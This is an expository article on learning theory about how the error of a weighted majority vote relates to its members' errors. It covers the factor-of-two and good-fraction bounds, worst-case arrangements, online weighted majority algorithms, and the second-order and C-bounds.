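# Weighted majority votes over many hypotheses: how the error of the vote is bounded by the error of its members

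## Weighted votes and how their errors are counted

A weighted vote combines many classifiers into one. Each classifier has a weight and assigns a label to the input, and the vote returns the label with the most total weight. Such votes are common in machine learning. Bagging trains the same learning method on many random resamples of one data set and takes a majority vote over the results. A random forest does this with decision trees and also randomizes how each tree grows. Boosting trains classifiers one after another, with extra emphasis on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Bayesian averaging weights every hypothesis by its probability given the data. Sampling a language model's answer to the same question twenty times and keeping the most frequent answer is also a vote. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) also treats a support vector machine,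 and even a neuron in the last layer of a neural network, as a weighted vote over simpler functions.

The central question about a weighted majority vote is how often it errs when its members err at a known rate. The answer depends heavily on whether the members err on the same inputs, which is usually hard to know.

### Classifiers and the classes they come from

A classifier is a function h that takes an input x and returns a label h(x). Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a textbook, starts from a rule that predicts from a student's average homework grade, on a 100-point scale, whether the student will pass the final exam. The simplest such rule is a threshold: predict "pass" if the grade is at least a, and "fail" otherwise. Inputs come with their correct labels from a data distribution D, a fixed but unknown probability distribution over pairs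 (x, y). In the example, D describes which grades students have and how they then fare in the exam. The error rate of h is the chance that it mislabels a fresh pair from D:

L(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y]

This formula weights all mistakes equally, which is sometimes a poor choice. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm, where a missed fire costs a house worth 3 million Danish kroner and a false alarm costs a 2,000-kroner call-out. Most of the literature on two-label classification still weights all mistakes equally.

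A learner cannot compute L(h) directly because D is unknown. It has a training sample of n independent draws from D and a class H of candidate classifiers, such as all thresholds. A classifier from H that makes no mistakes on the sample is called consistent, or, usually in work on neural networks, an interpolator. Suppose that students with grades 41 and 55 failed and students with grades 62 and 78 passed. Every threshold above 55 and up to 62 is then consistent. These infinitely many thresholds give the same labels on the sample, but not all give the same label to a student with a grade of 58.

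The realizable setting assumes that some classifier in H makes no mistakes at all, so that L(h) = 0 for some h in H. For thresholds this means that one grade cleanly separates the students who pass from those who fail. Real exam results will not oblige, if only because two students with the same grade can fare differently. The agnostic setting drops the assumption, and the aim becomes a relative one. In the formulation of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the learner should return an h with

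L(h) ≤ inf L(g) + ε

where the infimum runs over all g in H. In words, h should come within ε of the best that the class has to offer. Dropping the assumption has a price. In the standard bounds, which *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) restates, the number of examples that suffices grows roughly as 1/ε in the realizable setting and as 1/ε² in the agnostic one. At ε = 1% that is a factor of about a hundred, constants and logarithms aside.

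Both numbers also grow with the richness of the class, and the usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way:

VC(H) = max {m : H produces all 2^m labellings of some m inputs}

Thresholds have VC dimension 1. A single grade can get either label, depending on where the threshold sits, but with two grades no threshold passes the lower one and fails the higher one. If the class also includes rules of the form "fail at a or above", two grades can take all four labellings. Three grades cannot take all eight, because no rule gives pass, fail, pass, so the VC dimension is 2. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) quotes the general result that linear threshold functions in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1, which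 gives 2 here. A low VC dimension severely limits the labellings a class can produce. On ten different grades, for example, one-way thresholds produce only 11 of the 1,024 conceivable labellings.

### The vote, its members and the wrong weight

Now give each classifier h a weight ρ(h) that is zero or positive, with all the weights adding up to one. A classifier with a weight is a voter. Write 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The weighted vote on x is then

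MV(x) = the label k with the largest Σ ρ(h) · 1[h(x) = k]

where the sum runs over all voters. The weights can come from anywhere. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, mention hand-set or learned weights on a finite list, a Bayesian posterior, and the distribution over trained models that random initialisation induces. With infinitely many voters the sum becomes an integral and nothing else changes.

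In the exam example, one such vote spreads its weight evenly over the consistent thresholds between 55 and 62. For a grade x in that gap, the thresholds at or below x predict a pass, and they hold (x − 55)/7 of the weight. This share reaches one half at x = 58.5, so the vote over infinitely many thresholds is itself a threshold at 58.5.

The average error of a vote is the weighted average of its voters' error rates:

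average error = Σ ρ(h) · L(h)

The average error also equals the probability that a single voter, drawn at random by weight, makes a mistake. The draw picks h with probability ρ(h), and h then errs with probability L(h) because the draw is independent of the input. Adding ρ(h) · L(h) over all the voters gives the probability of a mistake, which is the average error. This holds however the voters' mistakes are related.

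This random procedure is called the Gibbs classifier, and its error is the Gibbs error. The vote is often called the "Bayes classifier", an unfortunate name because it is also the standard term for the best classifier that any method could achieve on D. Few people want to deploy the random procedure. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, give the example of medical diagnosis, where a patient should get one reproducible answer and not a new draw at every visit. People use the vote instead, but the average error is still of interest because it is comparatively easy to estimate.

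The error of the vote can be lower or higher than the average error of its members. If the true cut-off in the exam example is 60, the vote mislabels a stretch of grades 1.5 points wide, while a randomly drawn threshold mislabels a stretch about 2.1 points wide on average.

To compare the two errors in general, fix an input and look at how much of the weight is wrong there. The wrong weight is

W(x) = Σ ρ(h) · 1[h(x) ≠ y]

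Strictly, W(x) depends on y as well as x, since with noisy labels the same input can have different correct answers. Its mean over random inputs, E[W(x)], is the average error, because averaging over voters and then over inputs gives the same number as averaging in the opposite order.

With two labels, the vote is right when W(x) is below one half and wrong when it is above. At exactly one half there is a tie. Seldin allows any rule for breaking ties, whereas Germain and colleagues count every tie as an error, which is the cautious convention when the aim is an upper bound. With three or more labels, a mistake still requires W(x) to be at least one half, but the converse fails. If 40% of the weight is on the correct label and two wrong labels have 30% each, the vote is right even though W(x) = 0.6. In every case, then,

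L(MV) ≤ P[W(x) ≥ 1/2]

So the average error is the mean of W(x), and the vote's error depends on how often W(x) reaches one half. The mean gives only limited information about how often this happens.

Much of the literature works with the margin instead, which is the weight on the correct label minus the weight on the wrong one. With two labels these weights are 1 − W(x) and W(x), so

margin = 1 − 2W(x)

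The margin runs from +1, when every voter is right, to −1, when every voter is wrong. The vote is wrong when the margin is zero or less, counting ties as errors. For more than two labels, Theisen and colleagues subtract the largest weight on any single wrong label from the weight on the correct label.

Two further quantities describe how the voters' mistakes overlap. Draw two voters independently by weight. On a given input each is wrong with chance W(x), so both are wrong with chance W(x)². The joint error, which Seldin calls the expected tandem loss, is the mean of this over inputs:

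joint error = E[W(x)²]

The same voter can come up twice in the two draws. For that reason a finite vote has some joint error even when no two of its members ever err together, unless all of them are perfect. The disagreement is the chance that the two voters give different labels. With two labels this happens when one is right and the other wrong, in either order:

disagreement = P[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] = E[2W(x)(1 − W(x))]

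Multiplying out gives a relation that holds whenever there are two labels:

joint error = average error − ½ · disagreement

The relation is useful in practice because whether two voters disagree does not depend on the correct label y. As Germain and colleagues note, one can therefore estimate the disagreement from unlabelled inputs. Labelled data are needed only to estimate the average error.

### Three voters, each wrong on 10% of inputs

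Suppose three voters with equal weight choose between two labels, and each has an error rate of 10%. Their average error is 10% no matter which examples each one gets wrong. The vote is wrong when at least two of the three are wrong.

If the mistakes never overlap, 30% of inputs have exactly one wrong voter and the other 70% have none. The two correct voters outvote the wrong one, so the vote's error is 0%.

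If three voters are each wrong on 10% of inputs and their mistakes are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%, since there are three possible pairs. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.1%, so the majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of inputs. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 describes what happens to such a vote as more independent voters are added.

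If the three voters make identical mistakes, they are all wrong on the same 10% of inputs, so the vote's error is also 10%.

The worst arrangement comes from Bax (2021), in *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble*. Each of the three pairs of voters is wrong together on its own 5% of inputs, where the remaining voter is right. Every voter belongs to two pairs, so its error rate is 5% + 5% = 10%, as required. The vote is wrong on all three sets of inputs, so its error rate is 3 × 5% = 15%. No arrangement does worse, because the three voters' error rates add up to 30% and at least two voters must be wrong for the vote to be wrong, which limits the vote's error rate to 30% / 2 = 15%. Bax's arrangement reaches this limit because whenever any voter is wrong, exactly two are, the fewest that can make the vote wrong.

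| How the mistakes fall | Average error | Disagreement | Joint error | Vote's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overlap | 10% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Independent | 10% | 12% | 4% | 2.8% |
| Identical | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Worst arrangement | 10% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 15% |

Mixtures of these arrangements produce every vote error between 0% and 15%, so the average error alone only limits the vote's error to a wide range. The joint error narrows that range but doesn't determine the vote's error either. The worst arrangement has more disagreement and a lower joint error than three identical voters, yet its vote is wrong 1.5 times as often. Diversity among voters usually helps, but here it produces narrow wrong majorities.

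When the overlap is unknown, the average error still fixes the mean of W(x), and the vote is correct wherever W(x) is below one half. Bounding the vote's error therefore requires a limit on how often W(x) can reach one half, given its mean. Markov's inequality provides one. It states that a non-negative quantity with mean μ reaches a level t > 0 with probability at most μ/t. This holds because the cases in which the quantity reaches t contribute at least t times their probability to the mean, and the other cases, being non-negative, cannot lower it.

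Markov's inequality can be very loose. Seldin applies it to ten flips of a fair coin, where the mean number of heads is 5, and finds that the chance of eight or more heads is at most 5/8. The true chance is about 5.5%. But the inequality uses only the mean, and for some distributions, including Bax's arrangement, it is exact. Three equal voters produce a wrong majority only when W(x) is at least 2/3, and Markov's inequality with μ = 0.1 and t = 2/3 gives a bound of 15%, which equals the error in Bax's arrangement. With arbitrary weights, a vote can fail as soon as W(x) reaches 1/2, so the bound is 20%, twice the average error.

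## Why a vote errs at most a constant times as often as its typical member

The 20% in the last example is one case of a general rule. A vote errs only where W(x) ≥ 1/2, so Markov's inequality with t = 1/2 gives

L(MV) ≤ P[W(x) ≥ 1/2] ≤ 2 · E[W(x)] = 2 · average error

If the voters err on 1% of inputs on average, the vote errs on at most 2%. This bound holds regardless of how many voters there are, how they were trained, or how their mistakes overlap. It also means that if the vote errs on 10% of inputs, the voters must err on at least 5% on average.

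Germain and colleagues prove the same bound one input at a time. On every input,

1[MV(x) ≠ y] ≤ 2W(x)

If the vote is right, the left side is 0 and there is nothing to show. If it is wrong, the left side is 1 and the right side is at least 1. Averaging over inputs then gives the factor of two. Because the inequality holds for each input, the average can run over any collection of inputs, such as the training sample, the patients over seventy, or next year's data, provided that both error rates refer to the same collection. For example, voters with an average error of 1% overall may err on 10% of some small group, and within that group the bound on the vote's error is 20%.

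The argument also covers voters whose outputs express degrees of confidence. Germain and colleagues code the two labels as −1 and +1 and let a voter return any number f(x) between them, with a loss of (1 − y·f(x))/2, where y is the correct label. If the correct label is +1, a voter that returns 0.4 has a loss of 0.3, and one that returns −0.4 has a loss of 0.7. The vote is the sign of the weighted mean of the outputs. Whenever that sign is wrong, the weighted mean of y·f(x) is zero or less, so the weighted mean loss is at least one half, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

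Germain and colleagues describe the factor of two as well known and credit John Langford and John Shawe-Taylor (2002) and David McAllester (2003), among others. Both papers used the PAC-Bayesian approach to prove margin guarantees. This approach uses a sample to bound the average error of randomly drawn classifiers. Applying such a guarantee to the vote doubles the bound, though Langford and Shawe-Taylor showed that the factor sometimes shrinks to 1 + ε. In *Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds*, McAllester gave an explicit solution to an optimisation problem that Langford and Shawe-Taylor had left in their bound.

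The bound can be almost useless. If exactly 49% of the weight is wrong on every input, the average error is 49% and the bound is 98%, yet the vote never errs. Germain and colleagues use this extreme case to argue that error rates alone don't capture what makes voting work, which is that voters can make up for each other's mistakes. Boosting often combines voters that are barely better than guessing, so doubling their average error gives no useful guarantee. Theisen and colleagues call the bound "almost always uninformative in practice". That seems right for predicting whether a vote will improve on its members, but a limit of twice their average error is quite informative about how much damage voting can do when the members are already accurate.

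### When most of the weight is on good voters

A few terrible members can greatly raise the average error. Suppose 90% of the weight is on voters that err on 1% of inputs, and the other 10% is on voters that err on every input. The average error is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%, so the factor-two bound is 21.8%. But voters with a tenth of the weight cannot decide the vote alone. For the vote to fail, good voters with another 40% of the weight must be wrong on the same input, which can't happen often.

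To make this exact, let G be a set of good voters with total weight 1 − α, where α is below 1/2, and let each of them have an error rate of at most ε. Count only the wrong weight inside G:

W_G(x) = Σ ρ(h) · 1[h(x) ≠ y], with the sum over h in G

The remaining voters add at most α to the wrong weight. So wherever the vote errs, W_G(x) must be at least 1/2 − α. The mean of W_G(x) is the sum of ρ(h) · L(h) over G, which is at most (1 − α)ε. Markov's inequality with t = 1/2 − α gives

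L(MV) ≤ (1 − α)ε / (1/2 − α)

In the example, this bound is 0.9 × 1% / 0.4 = 2.25%, about a tenth of the bound from doubling the average. The table compares the two bounds when the bad voters are always wrong.

| Weight on bad voters, α | Good-fraction bound | The same with ε = 1% | Twice the average error with ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2ε | 2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 2.25ε | 2.25% | 21.8% |
| 0.25 | 3ε | 3% | 51.5% |
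| 0.4 | 6ε | 6% | 81.2% |

The good-fraction bound rises steeply beyond that, to 11ε at α = 0.45 and 51ε at α = 0.49. No such bound is possible at α = 1/2, because if half the weight is always wrong, the other half can at best force a tie. A good median voter is therefore not enough. The good voters must hold more than half the weight, and the bound depends on how much more.

We don't need to know which voters are good, because the vote uses all of them and the set G appears only in the proof. We can therefore choose G to make the bound as small as possible. The voters in G need only have error ε on average. As long as G keeps more than half of the weight, leaving a voter out of G lowers the bound exactly when that voter's error rate is above the current bound. In the example, the bound with everyone in G is 21.8%, and the bad voters err on 100% of inputs, so leaving them out lowers it. If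 they had erred on just 2% of inputs, the factor-two bound with everyone in G would have been 2 × (0.9% + 0.2%) = 2.2%, slightly better than the 2.25% from leaving them out of G.

### Arrangements that reach the bounds

Neither bound can be lower without further assumptions. For example, the factor of two is reached when two voters have equal weight and each is wrong on a different 10% of inputs. They tie on 20% of inputs, so if ties count as errors, the vote errs twice as often as either voter.

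An example that depends on ties may look like a cheat, but an odd number of equal voters does nearly as well without them. Bax proves that for m voters, with m odd and an average error p below one half, the largest possible error of the vote is

2p(1 − 1/(m + 1))

The three-voter arrangement with a 15% error rate is the smallest interesting case. For larger m, suppose the voters sit in a circle and a region of inputs with probability q is divided into m equal parts. On the first part, voter 1 and the next (m − 1)/2 voters around the circle are wrong. On the second part, voter 2 and the next (m − 1)/2 voters are wrong, and so on around the circle. Outside the region, every voter is right.

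Everywhere in the region, exactly (m + 1)/2 voters are wrong, which is the smallest possible majority, so the vote errs with probability q. Each voter is wrong on (m + 1)/2 of the m parts, so its error rate is p = q(m + 1)/(2m). Solving for q gives 2pm/(m + 1), which is Bax's formula. By the same counting argument as for three voters, no arrangement gives the vote a higher error rate for the same p.

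The formula gives a worst-case error of 1.5p for three voters, 1.67p for five, 1.83p for eleven and 1.98p for 101. The worst case gets worse as the number of voters grows because the smallest possible majority gets closer to half the voters, so the same rate of individual mistakes can make the vote wrong more often.

An example for the good-fraction bound has ten voters of equal weight. Nine have an error rate of 1% and one is bad, so α = 0.1. A region with probability 2.25% is divided into nine parts of 0.25% each. On each part, the bad voter and four of the nine good voters are wrong, with the good voters taking turns as before. Each good voter is then wrong on four parts, or 1% of inputs. Five of the ten voters are wrong throughout the region, so the vote ties there, and giving the bad voter slightly more weight turns the ties into errors. The same construction works for any α below 1/2.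 The region then has probability (1 − α)ε/(1/2 − α), and good voters with total weight 1/2 − α take turns being wrong inside it.

The bad voter in this example has to be wrong only inside the region, so an error rate of 2.25% is enough for it to raise the vote's error to the bound.

In all of these arrangements, on any given input, either no good voter is wrong or exactly enough are wrong to make the vote wrong. Real voters also make many mistakes on inputs where only 5% or 20% of the weight is wrong, and these add to the average error without making the vote wrong. Theisen and colleagues accept that the factor of two is tight but regard the examples that reach it as pathological. Ruling out those examples requires information beyond the voters' error rates, such as their joint error.

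### Thresholds other than one half

One half matters only because a plain vote fails there. Markov's inequality works just as well at any other level τ between 0 and 1:

P[W(x) ≥ τ] ≤ average error / τ

The same argument applies to voting rules other than a bare majority. Suppose a vote gives an answer only if some label has at least 90% of the weight, and otherwise passes the case to a person. The vote can give a wrong answer only if W(x), the weight of the voters that err on x, is at least 0.9, so its rate of wrong answers is at most about 1.11 times the average error. It gives the right answer whenever W(x) is at most 0.1, so the chance that it gives a wrong answer or passes the case on is at most ten times the average error. If the voters err on 1% of inputs on average, at most about 1.11% of cases get a wrong answer, and at least 90% get the right one without human help.

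The threshold can also differ between the two labels. In the fire alarm example from the previous section, a missed fire is 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm, so suppose the alarm sounds when at least 20% of the weight is on "fire". It then misses a fire only if more than 80% of the weight is wrong, so it misses fires at most 1.25 times as often as its voters do on average. A false alarm requires at least 20% of the weight to be wrong, so the alarm gives false alarms at most 5 times as often as its voters do on average. This looser bound on false alarms is worth accepting because missed fires are so much worse.

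The threshold form also shows one way the factor of two can fall towards 1. If at least 95% of the weight is wrong whenever the vote errs, the vote's error is at most the average error divided by 0.95. When the voters nearly all err together, voting improves little on their average error, but it also adds almost nothing to it.

### More than two labels, and more than one correct answer

The factor of two also holds with many labels, because the vote still errs on x only if the wrong voters hold at least half the weight, W(x) ≥ 1/2. When a wrong label wins, it has at most W(x) of the weight and at least as much as the correct label, which has 1 − W(x). Seldin states the bound in this general form. With many labels, the vote's error reaches the bound only if nearly all of the wrong weight is on a single wrong label whenever the vote errs. The vote does better than the bound when the voters'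 mistakes are spread over many labels.

Scattering has the opposite effect when the votes scatter over several correct answers. A theorem has many valid proofs, and a chess position may have several winning moves. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learning when each input has a set of up to ℓ correct labels and a prediction counts as correct if it belongs to the set. A vote can then fail with much less than half of its weight on wrong labels. If three winning moves have 24% of the weight each and one blunder has 28%, the vote selects the blunder, although 72% of the weight is on winning moves.

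The right threshold turns out to be 1/(ℓ + 1). Let a be the total weight on incorrect labels, and suppose that an incorrect label wins. The winner has weight at most a. Each of the correct labels has no more weight than the winner, so together they have at most ℓa. All the weight that is not on incorrect labels is on correct ones, which gives 1 − a ≤ ℓa, or

a ≥ 1/(ℓ + 1)

By Markov's inequality at this threshold, the error of the vote is at most ℓ + 1 times the average error of its members. When ℓ = 1, this gives the same factor of two as before.

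The larger factor is attained in the following example with ℓ = 3. Four voters have equal weight, and a region with probability 40% is divided into four equal parts. On each part, a different voter blunders while the other three pick three distinct winning moves. Each voter therefore has an error rate of 10%. The four moves tie throughout the region, so the vote has an error rate of 40% when ties count as errors.

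Hanneke and colleagues use this threshold in their learning algorithms. To build an accurate vote from crude predictors, they need predictors with an error rate below 1/(ℓ + 1), rather than just below one half. If ℓ, the number of correct answers, has no limit, a low average error does not prevent the vote from being wrong. A hundred voters might produce 98 different valid proofs and two copies of the same invalid one, and the invalid proof would win. In some tasks, merging answers known to be equivalent, such as 1/2 and 0.5, before the vote helps by reducing ℓ.

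### The same count over time

Everything so far assumed fixed weights and a fixed distribution of inputs. The step from "the vote is wrong" to "at least half of the weight is wrong" needs neither assumption, and it was used in another part of learning theory long before the papers of 2002 and 2003. In that setting, inputs arrive one at a time. On each trial the vote predicts one of two labels, the correct label is revealed, and the weights can be adjusted before the next trial. The inputs can come from any source, even an opponent who wants the vote to fail.

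The simplest method of this kind is the halving algorithm. It starts with n classifiers, of which at least one never errs. On each trial it takes a majority vote among the classifiers that have made no mistake so far, and then discards every classifier that was wrong. Whenever the vote errs, at least half of the surviving classifiers were wrong, so at most half remain. After M mistakes at most n/2^M are left, and since the perfect classifier is always among them,

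M ≤ log2 n

In the exam example, take the 101 thresholds at whole grades from 0 to 100. If one of them fits every student, the halving algorithm makes at most six mistakes, regardless of the number or order of the students. With a million classifiers, the limit is nineteen. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, trace this scheme to work by Barzdin and Freivalds in 1972. They also note that if k of the n classifiers are perfect, the limit falls to log2(n/k), which is two mistakes when a quarter of the classifiers are perfect.

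The halving algorithm discards a classifier after a single mistake. If the best threshold is 60 and a student with a grade of 75 fails because of a fever, the algorithm discards every threshold up to 75, including the best one. After a few such students it may have no classifiers left. Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm reduces the weight of a mistaken classifier instead of removing it. All n classifiers start with weight 1. After each trial, the algorithm multiplies the weight of each classifier that was wrong by a fixed factor β between 0 and 1. With β = 0, it is the halving algorithm.

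The mistake bound comes from tracking the total weight T in two ways. Let W be the wrong weight on a trial, as a share of the current total. The wrong voters lose a fraction 1 − β of their weight, so the total changes from T to

T · (1 − (1 − β)W)

If the vote errs, W is at least 1/2, and the total shrinks to at most (1 + β)/2 times what it was. On other trials it cannot grow. It starts at n, so after M mistakes of the vote it is at most n · ((1 + β)/2)^M. On the other hand, a voter that has made m mistakes still has weight β^m, and the total cannot be less than that. Putting the two together,

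β^m ≤ n · ((1 + β)/2)^M

and taking logarithms,

M ≤ (log2 n + m · log2(1/β)) / log2(2/(1 + β))

This holds for every voter, and in particular for the best. At β = 1/2 the total loses at least a quarter of its value with each mistake of the vote. The denominator is log2(4/3), about 0.415, and the bound becomes

M ≤ 2.41 · (m + log2 n)

With 1,000 voters, the best of which makes 20 mistakes, the vote makes at most 72. Increasing the number of voters from a thousand to a million raises this limit by only about 24. Blum proves the bound in a few lines in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, for a learner who uses the yes-or-no forecasts of n experts to predict each day whether it will rain.

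Littlestone and Warmuth show that the algorithm has a counterpart to the good-fraction bound. If k of the n voters make at most m mistakes each, log2 n in the formula becomes log2(n/k), because the k good voters together keep a weight of at least k · β^m. With β = 1/2 and 90% of the voters good, the limit is 2.41m plus about 0.4. The good-fraction bound, applied to the sequence of trials, gives a limit of 2.25m for a vote with fixed equal weights, so updating the weights does not improve the guarantee in this case. But if only 10% of the voters are good, a vote with fixed weights can be wrong on every trial, while the weighted majority algorithm makes at most 2.41m + 8 mistakes.

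The starting weights need not be equal. If they differ, log2 n becomes the logarithm of the total starting weight divided by the starting weight of the voter in question, so this term is small for a voter that starts with a large share. Littlestone and Warmuth use this to handle infinite lists of voters. With starting weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which sum to one, the term for the i-th voter grows only with the logarithm of i. The practical version keeps a finite part of the list active and extends it as mistakes accumulate. Another variant stops reducing a voter's weight once its share has fallen to a small floor, so a voter that did badly early on can recover quickly if conditions change in its favour. If the trials fall into s stretches, each with its own best voter, the vote makes at most a constant times the sum of s · log n and the number of mistakes those best voters make on their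 own stretches.

### Why drawing one voter at random removes the factor of two

Making the penalty gentler, by raising β towards 1, lowers the factor in front of m from 2.41 towards 2 but increases the factor in front of log2 n without limit. At β = 0.9, the factors are 2.05 and 13.5.

No deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 2. If one voter always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and an opponent always announces the label that the algorithm did not predict, the algorithm errs on every trial. Exactly one voter errs on each trial, so the better voter errs on at most half of them.

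The randomized weighted majority algorithm keeps the weights but doesn't take a vote. On each trial it draws a single voter, with probability proportional to the current weights, and repeats that voter's prediction. Its chance of a mistake on trial t is the wrong weight W_t, so the expected number of mistakes is the sum of the W_t. Blum's proof again follows the total weight, this time updating it on every trial and keeping the exact factor:

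n · Π (1 − (1 − β)W_t) ≥ β^m

where the product runs over all trials. Now take natural logarithms and use the fact that ln(1 − z) ≤ −z. This gives

ln n − (1 − β) · Σ W_t ≥ −m · ln(1/β)

and therefore

expected mistakes ≤ (m · ln(1/β) + ln n) / (1 − β)

At β = 1/2 this is about 1.39m + 2 ln n, and at β = 3/4 about 1.15m + 4 ln n. The factor in front of m now tends to 1 as β approaches 1. Adjusting β along the way can reduce the expected number of mistakes to m + ln n plus a term of order √(m ln n). Blum credits this refinement to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues.

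The next table shows both bounds for 1,000 voters, rounded to whole mistakes.

| β | Vote, best voter errs 20 times | Random voter, best errs 20 times | Vote, best errs 1,000 times | Random voter, best errs 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72 | 42 | 2,433 | 1,400 |
| 0.75 | 95 | 51 | 2,206 | 1,178 |
| 0.9 | 176 | 90 | 2,189 | 1,123 |

A mild penalty helps only in long sequences with many mistakes. In short sequences, the algorithm does better if it shifts weight quickly to the good voters.

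Randomizing helps on trials where slightly more than half of the weight is wrong. The vote makes a full mistake on such a trial, but the wrong voters lose about as much weight as on a nearly even trial that the vote gets right. With a random draw, the algorithm errs on these trials with probability of about one half, so the expected number of mistakes rises in step with the weight that the wrong voters lose. Blum says that randomizing "dilutes the worst case". This works only if the label is fixed before the draw, because an opponent who could see which voter the algorithm had drawn would have the same power as the opponent above.

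Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, removed the labels. In their setting, a gambler divides a fixed stake among several friends before each race, and each friend has a loss between 0 and 1. The gambler's loss is the weighted average of theirs, which takes the place of W_t in the calculation above. The bound has the same form for any bounded loss, with the total loss of the best friend in place of m. They also proved that if a set of friends starts with weight 1 − α and none of them loses more than m in total, ln n becomes ln(1/(1 − α)), which is about 0.1 when the set starts with 90% of the weight. Since n no longer appears, the result also covers infinitely many options, including a continuous range of thresholds. They derived the boosting algorithm AdaBoost from the same weight update.

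This doesn't make a random voter the better choice in ordinary use. With a fixed distribution and fixed weights, a randomly drawn voter has exactly the average error, while the vote's error can be anywhere from zero to twice that. Randomizing improves the guarantee but gives up the chance of doing much better. If 51 of 101 equally weighted voters are wrong on an input, the vote is wrong and a random voter errs with probability 50.5%. If 30 of them are wrong, the vote is right, but a random voter still errs almost 30% of the time.

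Intermediate choices are also possible. For example, drawing three voters at random and taking their majority lowers the 30% to 21% and barely changes the 50.5%. Bax shows that extra voters lower the error on inputs where fewer than half of the whole group are wrong, and raise it where more than half are, until the draw is so large that the outcome is certain. The best number to draw therefore depends on how often each count of wrong voters occurs. Bax proves that every odd number up to the size of the group is the best choice for some pattern of mistakes.

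## What is gained by assuming something about how voters err together

Assumptions about how the voters' mistakes overlap can lower the bound by ruling out the arrangements that reach the factor of two. These range from the least demanding, which concerns how often two voters err together, to the most demanding, that all the voters err independently.

### Counting joint mistakes

The proof of the factor of two applies Markov's inequality to W(x). Applying it to W(x)² brings in the joint error. Since W(x) reaches 1/2 exactly when W(x)² reaches 1/4,

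L(MV) ≤ P[W(x)² ≥ 1/4] ≤ 4 · E[W(x)²] = 4 · joint error

Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, proved this second-order bound for any number of labels. With two labels, the joint error is the average error minus half the disagreement, so the bound becomes

L(MV) ≤ 4 · average error − 2 · disagreement

Suppose ten equally weighted voters are each wrong on a different tenth of the inputs. Exactly one voter is wrong on each input, so the vote is never wrong. The average error is 10%, so the factor-two bound is 20%. The joint error is 0.1² = 1%, so the second-order bound is 4%.

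The second-order bound can also be the worse of the two. When all the voters are identical, the joint error is as large as the average error, so the bound is four times the average error.

The two bounds are equal when the joint error is half the average error. If a randomly chosen voter is wrong on a random input, a second randomly chosen voter is also wrong with probability joint error / average error. The second-order bound is therefore better when this probability is below one half. With two labels, this happens exactly when the disagreement exceeds the average error.

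### The C-bound

A vote with 30% of the weight wrong on every input never errs, but its second-order bound is 4 × 0.3² = 36%. The bound is loose because W(x)² measures how far the wrong weight is from zero, whereas the vote needs only to keep it below one half. Wu, Masegosa and colleagues (2021), in *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote*, measure the distance from an adjustable level μ below 1/2 instead. Wherever W(x) is at least 1/2, (W(x) − μ)² is at least (1/2 − μ)², so Markov's inequality gives

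L(MV) ≤ E[(W(x) − μ)²] / (1/2 − μ)²

Setting μ = 0 gives the second-order bound. To find the best μ, write a for the average error, which must be below 1/2, and v for the variance of W(x). The minimum is at μ = a − v/(1/2 − a), where the bound becomes

L(MV) ≤ v / (v + (1/2 − a)²)

This is the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, applied to W(x). With two labels, substituting the margin 1 − 2W(x) turns it into the usual form of the C-bound:

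L(MV) ≤ 1 − (mean margin)² / (mean squared margin)

The C-bound uses the best μ, and μ = 0 gives the second-order bound, so the C-bound is never looser. For the ten voters above, W(x) is always 0.1, so its variance is zero and so is the C-bound.

In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) had already derived a similar bound from the accuracy of a forest's trees and the correlation between them. It uses the ordinary Chebyshev inequality, which gives the variance of the margin divided by the square of the margin's mean. The C-bound is smaller because its denominator also includes the variance, but this makes it harder to estimate from a sample.

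Germain and colleagues show when the C-bound improves on the factor of two. Write d for the disagreement. With two labels, the mean margin is 1 − 2a and the mean squared margin is 1 − 2d, so the question is when

1 − (1 − 2a)² / (1 − 2d) ≤ 2a

Rearranging and dividing by 1 − 2a reduces this to 1 − 2d ≤ 1 − 2a, or d ≥ a. The same condition applies to the second-order bound. At d = a, all three bounds equal 2a. When the voters disagree more often than they err, the C-bound is the lowest and the factor-of-two bound is the highest. Bastian and colleagues note that when the voters err more often than they disagree, the factor-of-two bound is the lowest and the second-order bound is the highest.

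Germain and colleagues also show that when d ≥ a, the C-bound is the best possible bound from these two numbers. For example, three voters with independent mistakes and 10% error rates have a disagreement of 12% and a C-bound of 15.8%, although their vote errs on only 2.8% of inputs. A different vote could have half of its weight wrong on 15.8% of inputs and 2.5% of its weight wrong on the rest. It would tie on 15.8% of inputs, but its average error and disagreement would be the same as before, so we cannot use statistics about pairs of voters to distinguish the two cases.

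### When voters rarely disagree

There is a simpler bound for voters that disagree less often than they err. Compare the vote with one randomly drawn voter. One can be right and the other wrong only if they give different labels. The vote returns the most popular label, so a random voter differs from the vote no more often than it differs from a second random voter. The two error rates can therefore differ by at most the disagreement:

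average error − disagreement ≤ L(MV) ≤ average error + disagreement

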